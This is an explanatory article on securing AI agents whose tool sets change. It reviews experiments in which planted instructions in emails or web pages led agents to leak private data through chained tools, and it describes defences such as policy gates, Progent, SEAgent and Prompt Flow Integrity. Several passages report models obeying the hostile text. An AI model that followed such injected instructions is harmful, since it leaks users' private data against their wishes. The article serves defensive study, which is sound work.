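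A language model first labelled each tool from its description, and three reviewers checked the labels, settling disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 potentially risky tools. Cursor then ran these tools, where possible with planted data that would reveal whether a tool had read or sent it. A language model examined the logs, and the three reviewers checked its conclusions. They confirmed at least one of the three capabilities in 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools) from 370 servers (27.2% of all servers).

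| Capability | Confirmed tools | Servers with such a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |

A confirmed capability isn't necessarily a flaw. For example, a mail tool counts as risky because it can send mail, even though that is its purpose. The true number of tools with these capabilities is probably higher than the confirmed number, because about 30% of the servers required credentials that were hard to obtain, and others were complicated to install or didn't run reliably.

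The capabilities rarely occurred together. Of the 1,062 tools, 1,043 had only one, and two had all three. By the paper's breakdown, only nine servers offered more than one capability, and two offered all three. Someone who reviewed the servers separately would therefore find a complete route for a leak in almost none of them. The route usually appears only after a user connects several servers.

Most pairs are harmless, at least for leaks. In the same totals, about 77,000 of the nearly 75 million possible pairs, or roughly one in a thousand, join a private reader to a sender. A random set of 40 of these tools would contain 0.8 such pairs on average. A real office assistant would probably contain more because people want it to handle both files and mail.

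Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains of three popular tools to test whether the combinations could leak data. Nine chains used randomly paired tools from different servers, and one used tools from a single server. In each trial, a user made a routine request that brought planted instructions into the model's input, and Cursor ran its tools without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials.

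The only one of the ten chains that never worked combined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is easier to misdirect when the tools seem related. This is plausible but hard to establish from so few chains.

The choice of model had a large effect on whether data leaked. In a second experiment with one popular chain and five client programs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each leaked nothing in 75 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53. A dangerous combination of tools therefore leaks data only if the model also follows the hostile text. The models were from 2025, and a persistent attacker might have found wording that worked on the two that leaked nothing.

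Neither experiment changed the tool set during a session. The researchers connected all three tools beforehand, so an owner with a fixed set containing the same tools would have been just as exposed. Their results support the premise that harmless-looking tools can be dangerous in combination. Changing the tool set adds risk because it can complete a dangerous combination after the review. For example, if Mira's assistant can read web pages and private files but can't send anything out, adding a mail tool would complete the combination.

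### Whether a right can ever reach the wrong subject

Ideally, a reviewer would consider future permissions as well as present ones. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a right could ever reach a subject that shouldn't have it, which they called the *safety* question.

Their model uses an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each subject, such as a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. *Commands* change the matrix. A command can check that certain rights are present and then perform one or more of six operations: adding or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object.

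A starting matrix is *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that doesn't contain it. This definition doesn't specify whether the cell must have lacked the right in the starting matrix or only just before the command that enters it. Tripunitara and Li prefer the first reading in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, and show that the main result holds under both.

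A small example of theirs includes two commands that can produce a leak in three steps:

- *Grant read*: if the giver owns a file and can read it, enter the right to read it in the receiver's cell.
- *Transfer ownership*: if the giver owns a file, enter ownership in the receiver's cell and delete it from the giver's.

Suppose the head of personnel at Mira's firm owns a salary summary that Jonas, the trainee, must never read. The table shows each person's rights to the file, which would form one column of the full matrix.

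| Step | Head of personnel | Mira | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Own, read | None | None |
| 1. The head of personnel grants Mira the right to read | Own, read | Read | None |
| 2. The head of personnel transfers ownership to Mira | Read | Own, read | None |
| 3. Mira grants Jonas the right to read | Read | Own, read | Read |

Mira needed both ownership of the file and the right to read it before she could share it, and she received them in separate steps that each satisfied the rules. A reviewer who looked only at Jonas's rights would have seen no problem after the second step.

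Ordinary sharing also adds rights to new cells, so the question is useful only if the firm says whom it trusts. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before looking for leaks. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, object that an untrusted subject might still use a trusted one as an intermediary. They keep trusted subjects in the matrix but ignore any sequence of changes that includes one initiated by a trusted subject.

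If the firm trusts only the head of personnel, the file is safe from Jonas at the start and after the first step, because Mira can't pass on the right to read. It becomes unsafe after the second step, before Jonas has received anything. The head of personnel could therefore use the safety question to decide whether to transfer ownership.

### When an algorithm can answer

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system that the 1976 model can describe. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that an access matrix can simulate a *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's memory tape, and the subjects' rights record the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether that right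 leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

Restricting the commands can make the question decidable.

| Type of system | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Any system in the 1976 model | No |
| Commands never delete rights or destroy subjects or objects | No |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |
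| No command creates a subject or object | Yes, but the time required probably grows exponentially |
| Graham and Denning's scheme for letting owners control access | Yes, in time proportional to the cube of the input size |
| Take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* give the result for systems that never remove anything. Another set of slides, *Decidability* (2014), adds that the question becomes decidable for these systems if each command checks only one condition. Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 proof for commands with one operation, but supplied a new proof of the same result. Harrison and colleagues considered systems limited to one-operation commands too restricted to be realistic.

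Graham and Denning's scheme is more useful because it includes ordinary actions such as granting access and transferring ownership. Li and Tripunitara developed the algorithm for it partly to dispel what they call the myth that safety is undecidable whenever users control access to their own files.

In the *take-grant model*, arrows show which rights each subject has over other subjects and objects. A subject with the *take* right over another can acquire any right the other has, and a subject with the *grant* right can give the other any right of its own. For example, if Jonas's agent can take rights from Mira's agent, and Mira's agent can read the salary summary, Jonas's agent can gain the right to read it too. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights.

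Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warn that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways. Yet in the take-grant model, a fast algorithm can decide whether a right can spread, even if subjects can create any number of objects. That speed requires a less flexible model, which cannot let one agent take only the calendar rights of another. The model therefore represents an agent that inherits all of another's rights better than one with a narrow grant.

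These results apply to agents only by analogy. An analyst could treat agents as subjects, tools as objects and the arrival of a new tool as a creation command, but none of these papers proves that a real harness matches any of the models. Despite the general result, Mira's assistant may still be possible to analyse, since its harness may have only two or three simple rules for adding tools. A designer can apply these results by choosing rules for change that someone can check.

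The matrix would also not show the leaks that Zhao and colleagues produced. Their agents already had the rights to read private data and send messages, so no cell gained a right. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the attacker gained authority without gaining permission. A complete analysis would have to track information as well as rights.

### A smaller set at every step

A changing tool set can also be much smaller than a fixed one. To summarize an email, Mira's assistant only needs to find and read it. A fixed set would also include tools for sending and deleting mail, because other requests might need them, and those tools would be available while the model read a stranger's message. A harness that builds a new set for each step can leave them out.

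*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a harness that limits which tools an agent can use at each step. Every tool has a *contract* that lists the facts required before it can run, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorization it requires. For example, a mail tool might require a draft and a confirmed recipient. The harness searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the user's goal, and exposes only those that could come next. It withholds any medium-risk or high-risk tool that lacks authorization.

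Several sequences may reach the same goal, so the harness chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = total cost of the tools + *λ* × total risk of the tools.

Low-risk tools have a risk of 0, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The owner sets *λ* to decide how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid a risky tool. If authorization is missing, the harness looks for a trusted way to obtain it, such as asking Mira to confirm the recipient. If it finds none, it withholds the risky tool.

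The design was tested in a simulated office with about 100 tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorization for it, or when the task didn't need it. For each of these 80 tasks, three differently worded pieces of planted text told the agent to use a risky tool without authorization, making 240 attacks. The agent was a simple program that obeyed the planted text whenever it could see the tool, so an attack could fail only if the harness had hidden the tool.

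| Tools shown to the agent | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run with the current facts | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those that came next on the shortest path to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those chosen by the risk-aware harness, with *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

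All five methods completed every task, so the smaller sets didn't make the agent less useful here. With *λ* set to 0.5, however, the risk-aware harness favored short paths through risky tools, then withheld those tools for lack of authorization. Overall success fell to 89%, and half of the tasks that required authorization failed.

Showing only the tools that matched the wording of the request removed about 90% of the risky ones, but every attack still succeeded because the tool the attacker wanted remained visible. A request to summarize an email resembles the description of a tool that sends email, so ordinary tool search may have the same problem.

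Iyer and Babu repeated the last two methods with seven language models in place of the simple program. For every model, 25% of attacks succeeded when the harness showed the next tools on the shortest path, and none succeeded with the risk-aware harness. The 25% matches the 20 of 80 tasks that Iyer and Babu designed with a risky shortcut, and the harness required a model to choose a visible tool wherever the interface allowed it. The identical rates therefore don't mean that the models were equally vulnerable.

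The protection depends on who can supply the authorization. When Iyer and Babu let the planted text forge it, attacks on the risk-aware harness succeeded 25% of the time, up from 0% and the same as without the authorization check. Their benchmark also accepts weak evidence of authorization. Reading an email can count as confirming the recipient and approving deletion, although a user who opens a message hasn't necessarily agreed to either. They wrote the tasks, attacks and risk labels themselves, and haven't yet tested the harness on anyone else's benchmark.

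The harness must also refuse calls to hidden tools. It can't prevent misuse of an authorized tool or catch a harmful value in a permitted call. Its risk labels apply to individual tools, so they don't show when two tools are dangerous together. For example, a tool that reads private data might be available at the second step and a tool that can send it at the sixth. The data can remain in the model's input between those steps, even though the two tools never appear in the same list.

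Despite these limits, the experiment refutes the claim that a changing set must be riskier than a fixed one. It doesn't show that an agent can safely accept unfamiliar tools, because all the changes took place within a catalogue whose tools had contracts before the agent started. If a server added a new tool during the session, someone would have to write its contract or trust a program to infer one.

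### Control, upper bounds and review

Kim et al. and Iyer and Babu reach different conclusions partly because they make different comparisons. An agent that can use arbitrary tools has more ways to cause harm than one restricted to a known set, but an agent that sees only a few tools from a known set has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can use the whole set at every step.

Let *A* be the tools the owner approved and *V<sub>t</sub>* the tools the agent can call at step *t*. If every *V<sub>t</sub>* is contained in *A*, and the tools still behave as they did at the review, then changing the set doesn't allow any sequence of calls that would have been impossible with all of *A* available throughout. This helps only if the owner considered *A* as a whole, because approving 40 tools separately could still miss two tools that are dangerous together.

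The bound fails as soon as one *V<sub>t</sub>* contains a tool outside *A*. It also fails in a rug pull.

| Arrangement at Mira's firm | Who or what selects the tools | Does the approved catalogue still set the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness shows a few of 40 approved tools, depending on the phase of the task | The harness's own program | Yes |
| The model searches the same 40 tools | The model, possibly under the influence of hostile text | Yes |
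| A server's new tools become available automatically | The server's owner | No |
| A server's new tools wait until the administrator has checked them alongside the existing ones | The administrator, from what the server offers | Yes, and only she can extend it |

The first arrangement should be safer than a fixed list of all 40 tools if the harness refuses calls to the hidden ones. Search offers less protection because hostile text might cause it to return any of the 40, but its worst case is no worse than the fixed list. Automatic additions best support the argument that change adds risk, since the server's owner can enable actions that nobody at the firm has considered.

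Waiting for a review prevents this only if the administrator looks beyond the new tool's own description. A tool that posts messages to a website may be harmless by itself but risky if the assistant can also read private files. Checking for such combinations takes time, and a firm whose servers change every day may be tempted to skip it. The administrator could reduce the work by automatically approving new tools that can neither read private data nor send anything out, provided the harness or operating system enforces those limits. Otherwise she would be relying on the supplier's description.

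## Enforcing limits outside the model

The administrator at Mira's firm could write a limit into the assistant's prompt, such as "never email anyone outside the firm". This takes a minute and would often work, but the prompt only changes what the model is likely to propose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of limit to memory protection that works only most of the time. If a model refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who uses earlier failures to choose new inputs should do better.

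The model can also lose the instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which software that condenses long conversations kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. It also cites a study of the rule files that developers write for agents, in which between 84% and 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

### One call through a policy gate

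A *policy gate* is software that checks each proposed call and that hostile text can't persuade. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Redpanda, a data-software company.

Suppose Mira asks her assistant to summarize today's mail and send the summary to her colleague Tomas. One of the messages comes from a stranger and tells the assistant to forward her latest invoices to him. The model proposes a call that does so. A gate of this kind would handle the call as follows:

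1. The platform tells the gate which agent is calling and for whom. This information doesn't come from the call's arguments, so the model can't claim to be a different agent.
2. A connector translates the call into terms that the policy covers: the action is sending, the recipient is the stranger's address, and the attachments are invoices.
3. The gate looks up the rules that match, along with any relevant history, such as earlier approvals.
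4. The gate permits the call, denies it or holds it for a decision. A held call does nothing while it waits, and the gate denies it if no answer arrives in time.
5. If the call runs, the gate can remove records or fields from the result before the model reads it.

The data owner sets the maximum permissions for this gate, and whoever builds the agent can only narrow them. The gate applies the most restrictive rule, so if the owner permits outside mail but the builder's rules require approval, the gate holds the message for approval. It denies any call that the owner hasn't permitted.

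Approvals need the same protection as rules. Shah and Kathrotia explain that an agent may retry a step or resume after a crash, so one approval can authorize several executions. The harness should therefore store each approval outside the prompt and count how many times the agent has used it. They also cite an audit of three agent frameworks, none of which checked argument values by default.

The connector in the second step can enforce limits only if the call has a clear meaning. An agent that operates a web browser proposes clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish opening an invoice from paying it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser sandbox that applies its rules to the messages sent to the website, where the two actions look different.

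Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified gate in 3,621 trials with four models and imitations of two business products, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the model's input, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action completed. The gate reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests (60.9%, down from 79.1%), although some of the unfulfilled requests may have required breaking a limit. Agents with the gate scored 21.8 percentage points higher on a combined measure of safe and useful completion.

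The gate didn't stop every inference. In one trial, an agent inferred information from the number of records left after filtering. Four answers contained an exact protected value that had never entered the model's input. The evaluation also left out lasting human approval, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a gate requires a person's approval.

### Rules that widen only with approval

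A gate for Mira's request needs rules that fit it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules and ordinary logic to control how they change. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a fixed recipient or a pattern the argument must match. Progent checks every call against the current rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. After each tool result, it may propose a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, can check whether the new policy would allow any call that the current one doesn't. If it wouldn't, Progent applies the change automatically. If the change only adds calls, Progent requires approval. The owner can send approval requests to a person, deny them all or approve them all.

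Some policy changes remove one permission and add another. Shi and colleagues define an expansion as a policy that allows a strictly larger set of calls, which doesn't clearly cover such a swap. They guarantee that without approval the permitted set can only shrink, so a swap must also count as an expansion.

For Mira's request, the first policy might allow reading today's mail and sending mail to Tomas. After the assistant reads the stranger's message, the model that updates the policy may ignore the message, or it may be misled and propose rules that allow opening the invoices and writing to the stranger. The solver finds that these rules allow new calls, and if Mira or a preset rule denies them, Progent blocks the forwarding. The assistant receives an error message and can still send the summary to Tomas.

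If nobody approves an expansion, the agent can take only actions that the first policy permits. But the solver compares each policy only with the one before it. If the first policy already allows mail to anyone, sending the invoices to the stranger requires no expansion, so nobody gets an alert. Progent also puts few limits on the wording of permitted messages, so the stranger might get a false payment instruction into the summary that Tomas receives.

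*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent doesn't address attacks on the text an agent writes. It adds that hand-written policies are prone to error, and that hostile tool results could lead the model that updates them to relax the rules. Progent's approval step addresses this last risk, but not if the owner has chosen to approve every expansion.

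Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated mail, messaging, banking and travel tasks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents remained as useful as before, and that 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

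### Rules about where information has been

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues propose, relies on labels and rules instead of trying to work out which calls Mira's request needs. Its administrator labels each tool in advance with what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. Agents and databases also get labels. While the agents run, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves between them, and it checks the graph against its rules before each tool call. This is *mandatory access control*, because the agents can't change the labels or the rules.

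A rule consists of a path, conditions on the labels along the path, and a response. One of Ji and colleagues' rules can be written as:

unfiltered external source → … → tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity: **deny**.

The dots stand for any steps in between, so the rule still applies if one agent passes the text to another. A similar rule for untrusted agents blocks the search agent's request that the smart-lock agent open the front door, because the path to the lock starts at an unverified agent.

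Suppose the administrator labels Mira's inbox as an unfiltered external source and sending mail as a highly sensitive write. SEAgent then blocks the message with the invoices, even if the model is completely fooled. It also blocks the summary for Tomas, because that call follows the same path from the inbox to the sending tool. Rules can also check arguments, so the administrator could add an exception for colleagues' addresses, but a carelessly written pattern might admit whale.example again.

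If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call. This goes against the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because a missing rule or a wrong label can let through a call that should be blocked. Under some rules, SEAgent prompts the user instead of refusing the call. The user can choose to always allow that pattern, which expands the set of permitted calls for later requests.

Ji and colleagues report 0% attack success on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of hostile instructions. Without a defence, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.14% of the time. IsolateGPT, which separates tools into compartments, reduced this to 0.82%. But when the researchers poisoned a database that IsolateGPT's central planning model consulted, attacks succeeded in 43% to 55% of cases, depending on the type of harm.

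The 0% result depends on correct labels, which the researchers produced with a language model and then checked by hand. An attack that goes from an unfiltered source to a sensitive tool matches the rule by construction, much as any correctly programmed gate would have passed NetInjectBench. The result is still useful because it shows that the rules covered all the attacks in these benchmarks. For untrusted agents and confused deputies, however, the evidence is a case study.

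The researchers also assume that tools come from a trusted supplier. This assumption leaves out many attacks on changing tool sets, including a tool that becomes harmful after approval or a calculator whose description contains instructions to read private files. If a tool labelled as a harmless reader secretly sends data out, the graph shows a harmless read. Signed tool definitions would prevent only some of these attacks.

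To measure usefulness, Ji and colleagues adapted API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks with 52 tools.

| Measure | Tools in the task | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls | 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| | 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| | 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | 1 | Not applicable | 5.26% | 0% |
| | 2 | Not applicable | 18.31% | 0% |
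| | 3 or more | Not applicable | 5.88% | 5.13% |
| Average time | 1 | 10.80 s | 21.98 s | 9.00 s |
| | 2 | 10.43 s | 34.08 s | 11.16 s |
| | 3 or more | 15.54 s | 64.42 s | 12.79 s |

SEAgent was faster and more accurate than IsolateGPT throughout. Its false alarms came from only two tasks, in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also let attackers target the agent through Wikipedia, most of which anyone can edit.

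The table leaves out SEAgent's memory component, which clears the agent's input after each request and uses a language model to select the earlier information that the next request needs. In a separate API-Bank test of this component, average accuracy was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for an undefended agent, and single-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83. In longer conversations between several agents, the component reduced the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by roughly a third. Those conversations ran without any rules enforced, so they don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

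### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

SEAgent lets the model read the stranger's message and then limits the actions that can follow. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) instead keeps the message from the agent that plans the task. Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) splits the assistant into a trusted agent, which has the user's permissions and reads only trusted text, and an untrusted agent, which reads everything else and has few tools, or none by default.

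Between them, PFI replaces untrusted text with labels such as "#DATA1". The trusted agent can put a label in a tool call, and PFI substitutes the real text when the call runs. The procedure for Mira's request is:

1. The trusted agent fetches today's mail and receives a label for each message.
2. It asks an untrusted agent for a summary, specifying that the answer should be a piece of text.
3. The untrusted agent reads the mail, including the stranger's instruction. It has no access to the invoices or the mail tool, so it can only return text, which PFI again replaces with a label.
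4. The trusted agent prepares a message to Tomas with the label as its body.
5. PFI detects untrusted data in a privileged call and shows Mira the text, its source and where it would go. If she approves, PFI sends the message.

The stranger can't cause the forwarding, because the agent that could do it never sees his instruction. He can still influence the summary, perhaps by adding a link to a fraudulent website. PFI would show Mira the text with the link, and she would have to notice the link.

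Some requests require the trusted agent to follow outside text. If Mira asks the assistant to find installation instructions for a program and carry them out, the trusted agent has to read those instructions. PFI prompts her to confirm that she trusts them and passes them to the trusted agent only if she does. This makes the request possible, but the trusted agent is no longer isolated from that text.

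Kim, Choi and Lee tested PFI with four models from 2024 on modified versions of AgentDojo and AgentBench OS, which contains command-line tasks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 39.18% to 81.44% of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and on at least 94.74% of the command-line tasks. With PFI, the rate was 0% for every model.

An attack counted as unsuccessful if the agent alerted the user, no matter how the user might have responded. An agent that raised an alert for every tool call therefore also scored 0%. PFI raised fewer alerts on AgentDojo, 1.49 per task compared with 4.11. The researchers report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged action, so the alert about Mira's harmless summary is correct even though she may consider it a nuisance.

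PFI also completed fewer tasks. In the main comparison, it finished 61.86% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 81.44% for the undefended agent, and 68.42% of the command-line tasks, compared with 89.47%. In about three-quarters of the failures that the researchers examined, the trusted agent had used a label incorrectly or asked a poor question about the hidden text. PFI also used 91% more tokens and took 63% longer on AgentDojo. On the command-line tasks, it used 254% more tokens and took 215% longer.

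These results aren't enough to rank Progent, SEAgent and PFI. All three papers use AgentDojo, but the researchers changed the tasks, chose different attacks and counted success differently. Even for the same system, IsolateGPT, attacks succeeded in 0.82% of cases in Ji and colleagues' test and on 72.16% of tasks in the PFI test by Kim, Choi and Lee. The PFI test included attacks that use false information instead of instructions, and it counted a task as successfully attacked if any attack worked.

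### Who writes the policy

Each of these defences can enforce a good policy, but somebody has to write it. On a phone, the developer of an app declares which permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the declaration with the app's code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the request can change. Their example is a user who asks an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose the right to comment. The harness could clear the agent's input and write a new policy, but the agent would lose useful context. If the harness keeps the context, hostile text in it may influence the new policy.

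An administrator can write rules before any hostile text arrives, as with SEAgent's labels, and can review and reuse them for every employee. But she doesn't know that Mira will want a summary sent to Tomas this afternoon, so she has to either allow all mail to colleagues or require Mira to ask for permission.

A model can write narrower rules once it has read the request. Progent's first policy is fairly well protected because it depends only on what the user wrote, but the model may misunderstand the request. Shah and Kathrotia mention a compromise in which a model extracts facts from the request, such as the recipient's name, and fixed rules determine what those facts permit. The administrator can then review the rules, but an incorrectly extracted fact still leads to a wrong decision.

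The firm can also grant new permissions for each task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A common type of broad token lets the assistant use roughly 40 tools on every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be enough, but if the user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, the assistant needs write permission. Someone must either issue a new token for every task or give the assistant more access than it usually needs.

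### A price for holding authority

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed letting an agent's authority expand and contract during a task. The agent starts with a small *baseline* and can receive more authority within an *envelope* set by its owner. Each addition expires. A *ceiling* forbids certain combinations entirely. In the main example, a session can't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends data out or changes something.

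Borrowed authority uses up a budget, which refills over time. The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × Σ *h<sub>g</sub>w<sub>g</sub>*,

where the sum covers every permission *g* that the agent has borrowed. The weight *w<sub>g</sub>* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h<sub>g</sub>* starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to the forbidden combination: it is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two.

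Suppose the assistant has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and must now fix a build in a public repository. Borrowing read permission for the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write permission brings the session closer to the ceiling, so both together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. The harness shows these rates to the *planner*, the part of the agent that chooses actions. The planner can then read first, borrow write permission only when the fix is ready, and return both permissions afterwards. In the worked example, this uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

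In another example, a hostile issue contains instructions for the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant gains read access to eight private repositories before the price exceeds its budget. The ceiling blocks it from publishing anything because the session already contains untrusted input and sensitive data. The block remains after the assistant gives up access to the private repositories, since their contents may still be in its input.

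Parkinson and colleagues evaluated the method only on these examples, which they generated with a short simulation, using numbers chosen to show how the method behaves. They didn't test whether a real planner would respond to the prices, which they call an open question. They propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer minimal privileges, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and also have an enforced budget. One of the tests would be ToolPrivBench, which measures unnecessary use of powerful tools.

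The component that issues credentials can refuse a forbidden combination or end a loan regardless of what the model does. This works only if every credential passes through that component, every tool is labeled correctly, and revoked credentials stop working quickly. The budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can still do harm within those limits, since disclosing a file can take only seconds.

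### Refusals, interruptions and excessive requests

The ceiling would probably also stop Mira's summary. Her inbox contains untrusted and private text, and sending mail uses an outgoing channel, so the session would have all three forbidden properties. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for a developer who wants to move private code to a public repository. They suggest having the owner approve an exception, or having a trusted step clean the data before a separate session uses it.

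The firm therefore has to choose between refusing some good calls and asking the user about them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless actions, so the figure doesn't show how often users approve attacks. But a user who has just approved 20 harmless calls may not check the next one carefully. PFI's 0% is best understood as a measure of how often the user gets a chance to stop an attack.

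It is also hard to tell from Progent's 6% figure how often users would be interrupted, because it counts policy updates instead of tasks. If each task involved five updates, and each update had an independent 6% chance of requiring approval, about 27% of tasks would interrupt the user at least once. Users might accept that for an hour's work but find it irritating for a short request.

Better information could make the remaining questions easier to answer. PFI shows where the text came from and how the agent would use it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest combining related requests and building the explanation from facts that the attacker can't alter. In their example, the owner would see one request for 22 private repositories during a task meant to summarize public issues. Most people would find that easier to judge than 22 separate prompts.

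Users can also ask for more than they should be given. If Jonas, the trainee, asks the research agent for the designers' salaries, a model that writes the smallest policy for his request will allow the agent to read them. PFI treats his words as trusted. SEAgent keeps users' histories separate, but its published rules check for untrusted sources, and Jonas isn't one. To refuse him, the gate has to identify him and apply a limit set by someone with authority over the salary data, as Millstone and colleagues' owner policy does.

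Mira can also ask for too much even when she wants only what she is entitled to. Shi and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to do whatever a coworker's email says. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the email, so the email that determines the new permissions could also contain an attack. A solver can show that the permissions have grown, but someone still has to decide whether the email justifies them.

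### What MCP requires

MCP's authorization rules standardize some of the credentials a gate relies on. They use OAuth, in which an *authorization server* issues tokens. The specification distinguishes between what a product must, should and may do.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the November 2025 revision, makes authorization optional. Products that support authorization should follow the specification when they connect over the web, but not when a server runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input and output. A separate draft has the same wording and says that such local servers should take credentials from their environment.

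The revision of 28 July 2026 tightened several rules. The table draws on the specification and on summaries from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, and WorkOS, a login software company whose summary covers the version released for review.

| Rule in the July 2026 revision | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A server publishes information that tells clients which authorization server to use | Required | MCP specification |
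| A client stores credentials separately for each authorization server, never uses them with another, and registers again if the server changes | Required | MCP change list |
| A client states which MCP server a token is for | Required | WorkOS |
| A client checks the identity of the authorization server when the reply includes it | Required | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Clients and authorization servers support identification through a published description of the client | Advised | MCP specification |
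| They support an older method of automatic registration | Allowed, but deprecated | MCP specification |

If the July revision kept authorization optional, "required" applies only to products that choose to support it, and a server with no login could still comply with MCP.

According to WorkOS, the requirement to name the intended server prevents a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another one. The requirement to keep credentials separate stops a client from presenting a credential to an authorization server that didn't issue it.

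None of the rules in the table checks whether a call fits the user's task. Mira's assistant could forward the invoices using a valid token that the right authorization server issued for the right mail server. To stop the message, the firm would need a narrower token or a gate that examines the recipient and attachments. Local servers depend even more on such limits, because a credential in the environment gives ambient authority to any program that can read it.

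Identifying an agent doesn't determine what it is allowed to do either. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national identity system that links each agent to a legally responsible person or organization. Two public agencies hold the records separately, and an investigator needs a legal order for each to find out who owns an agent. Such a system could help establish who is responsible for the forwarded invoices, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending them.
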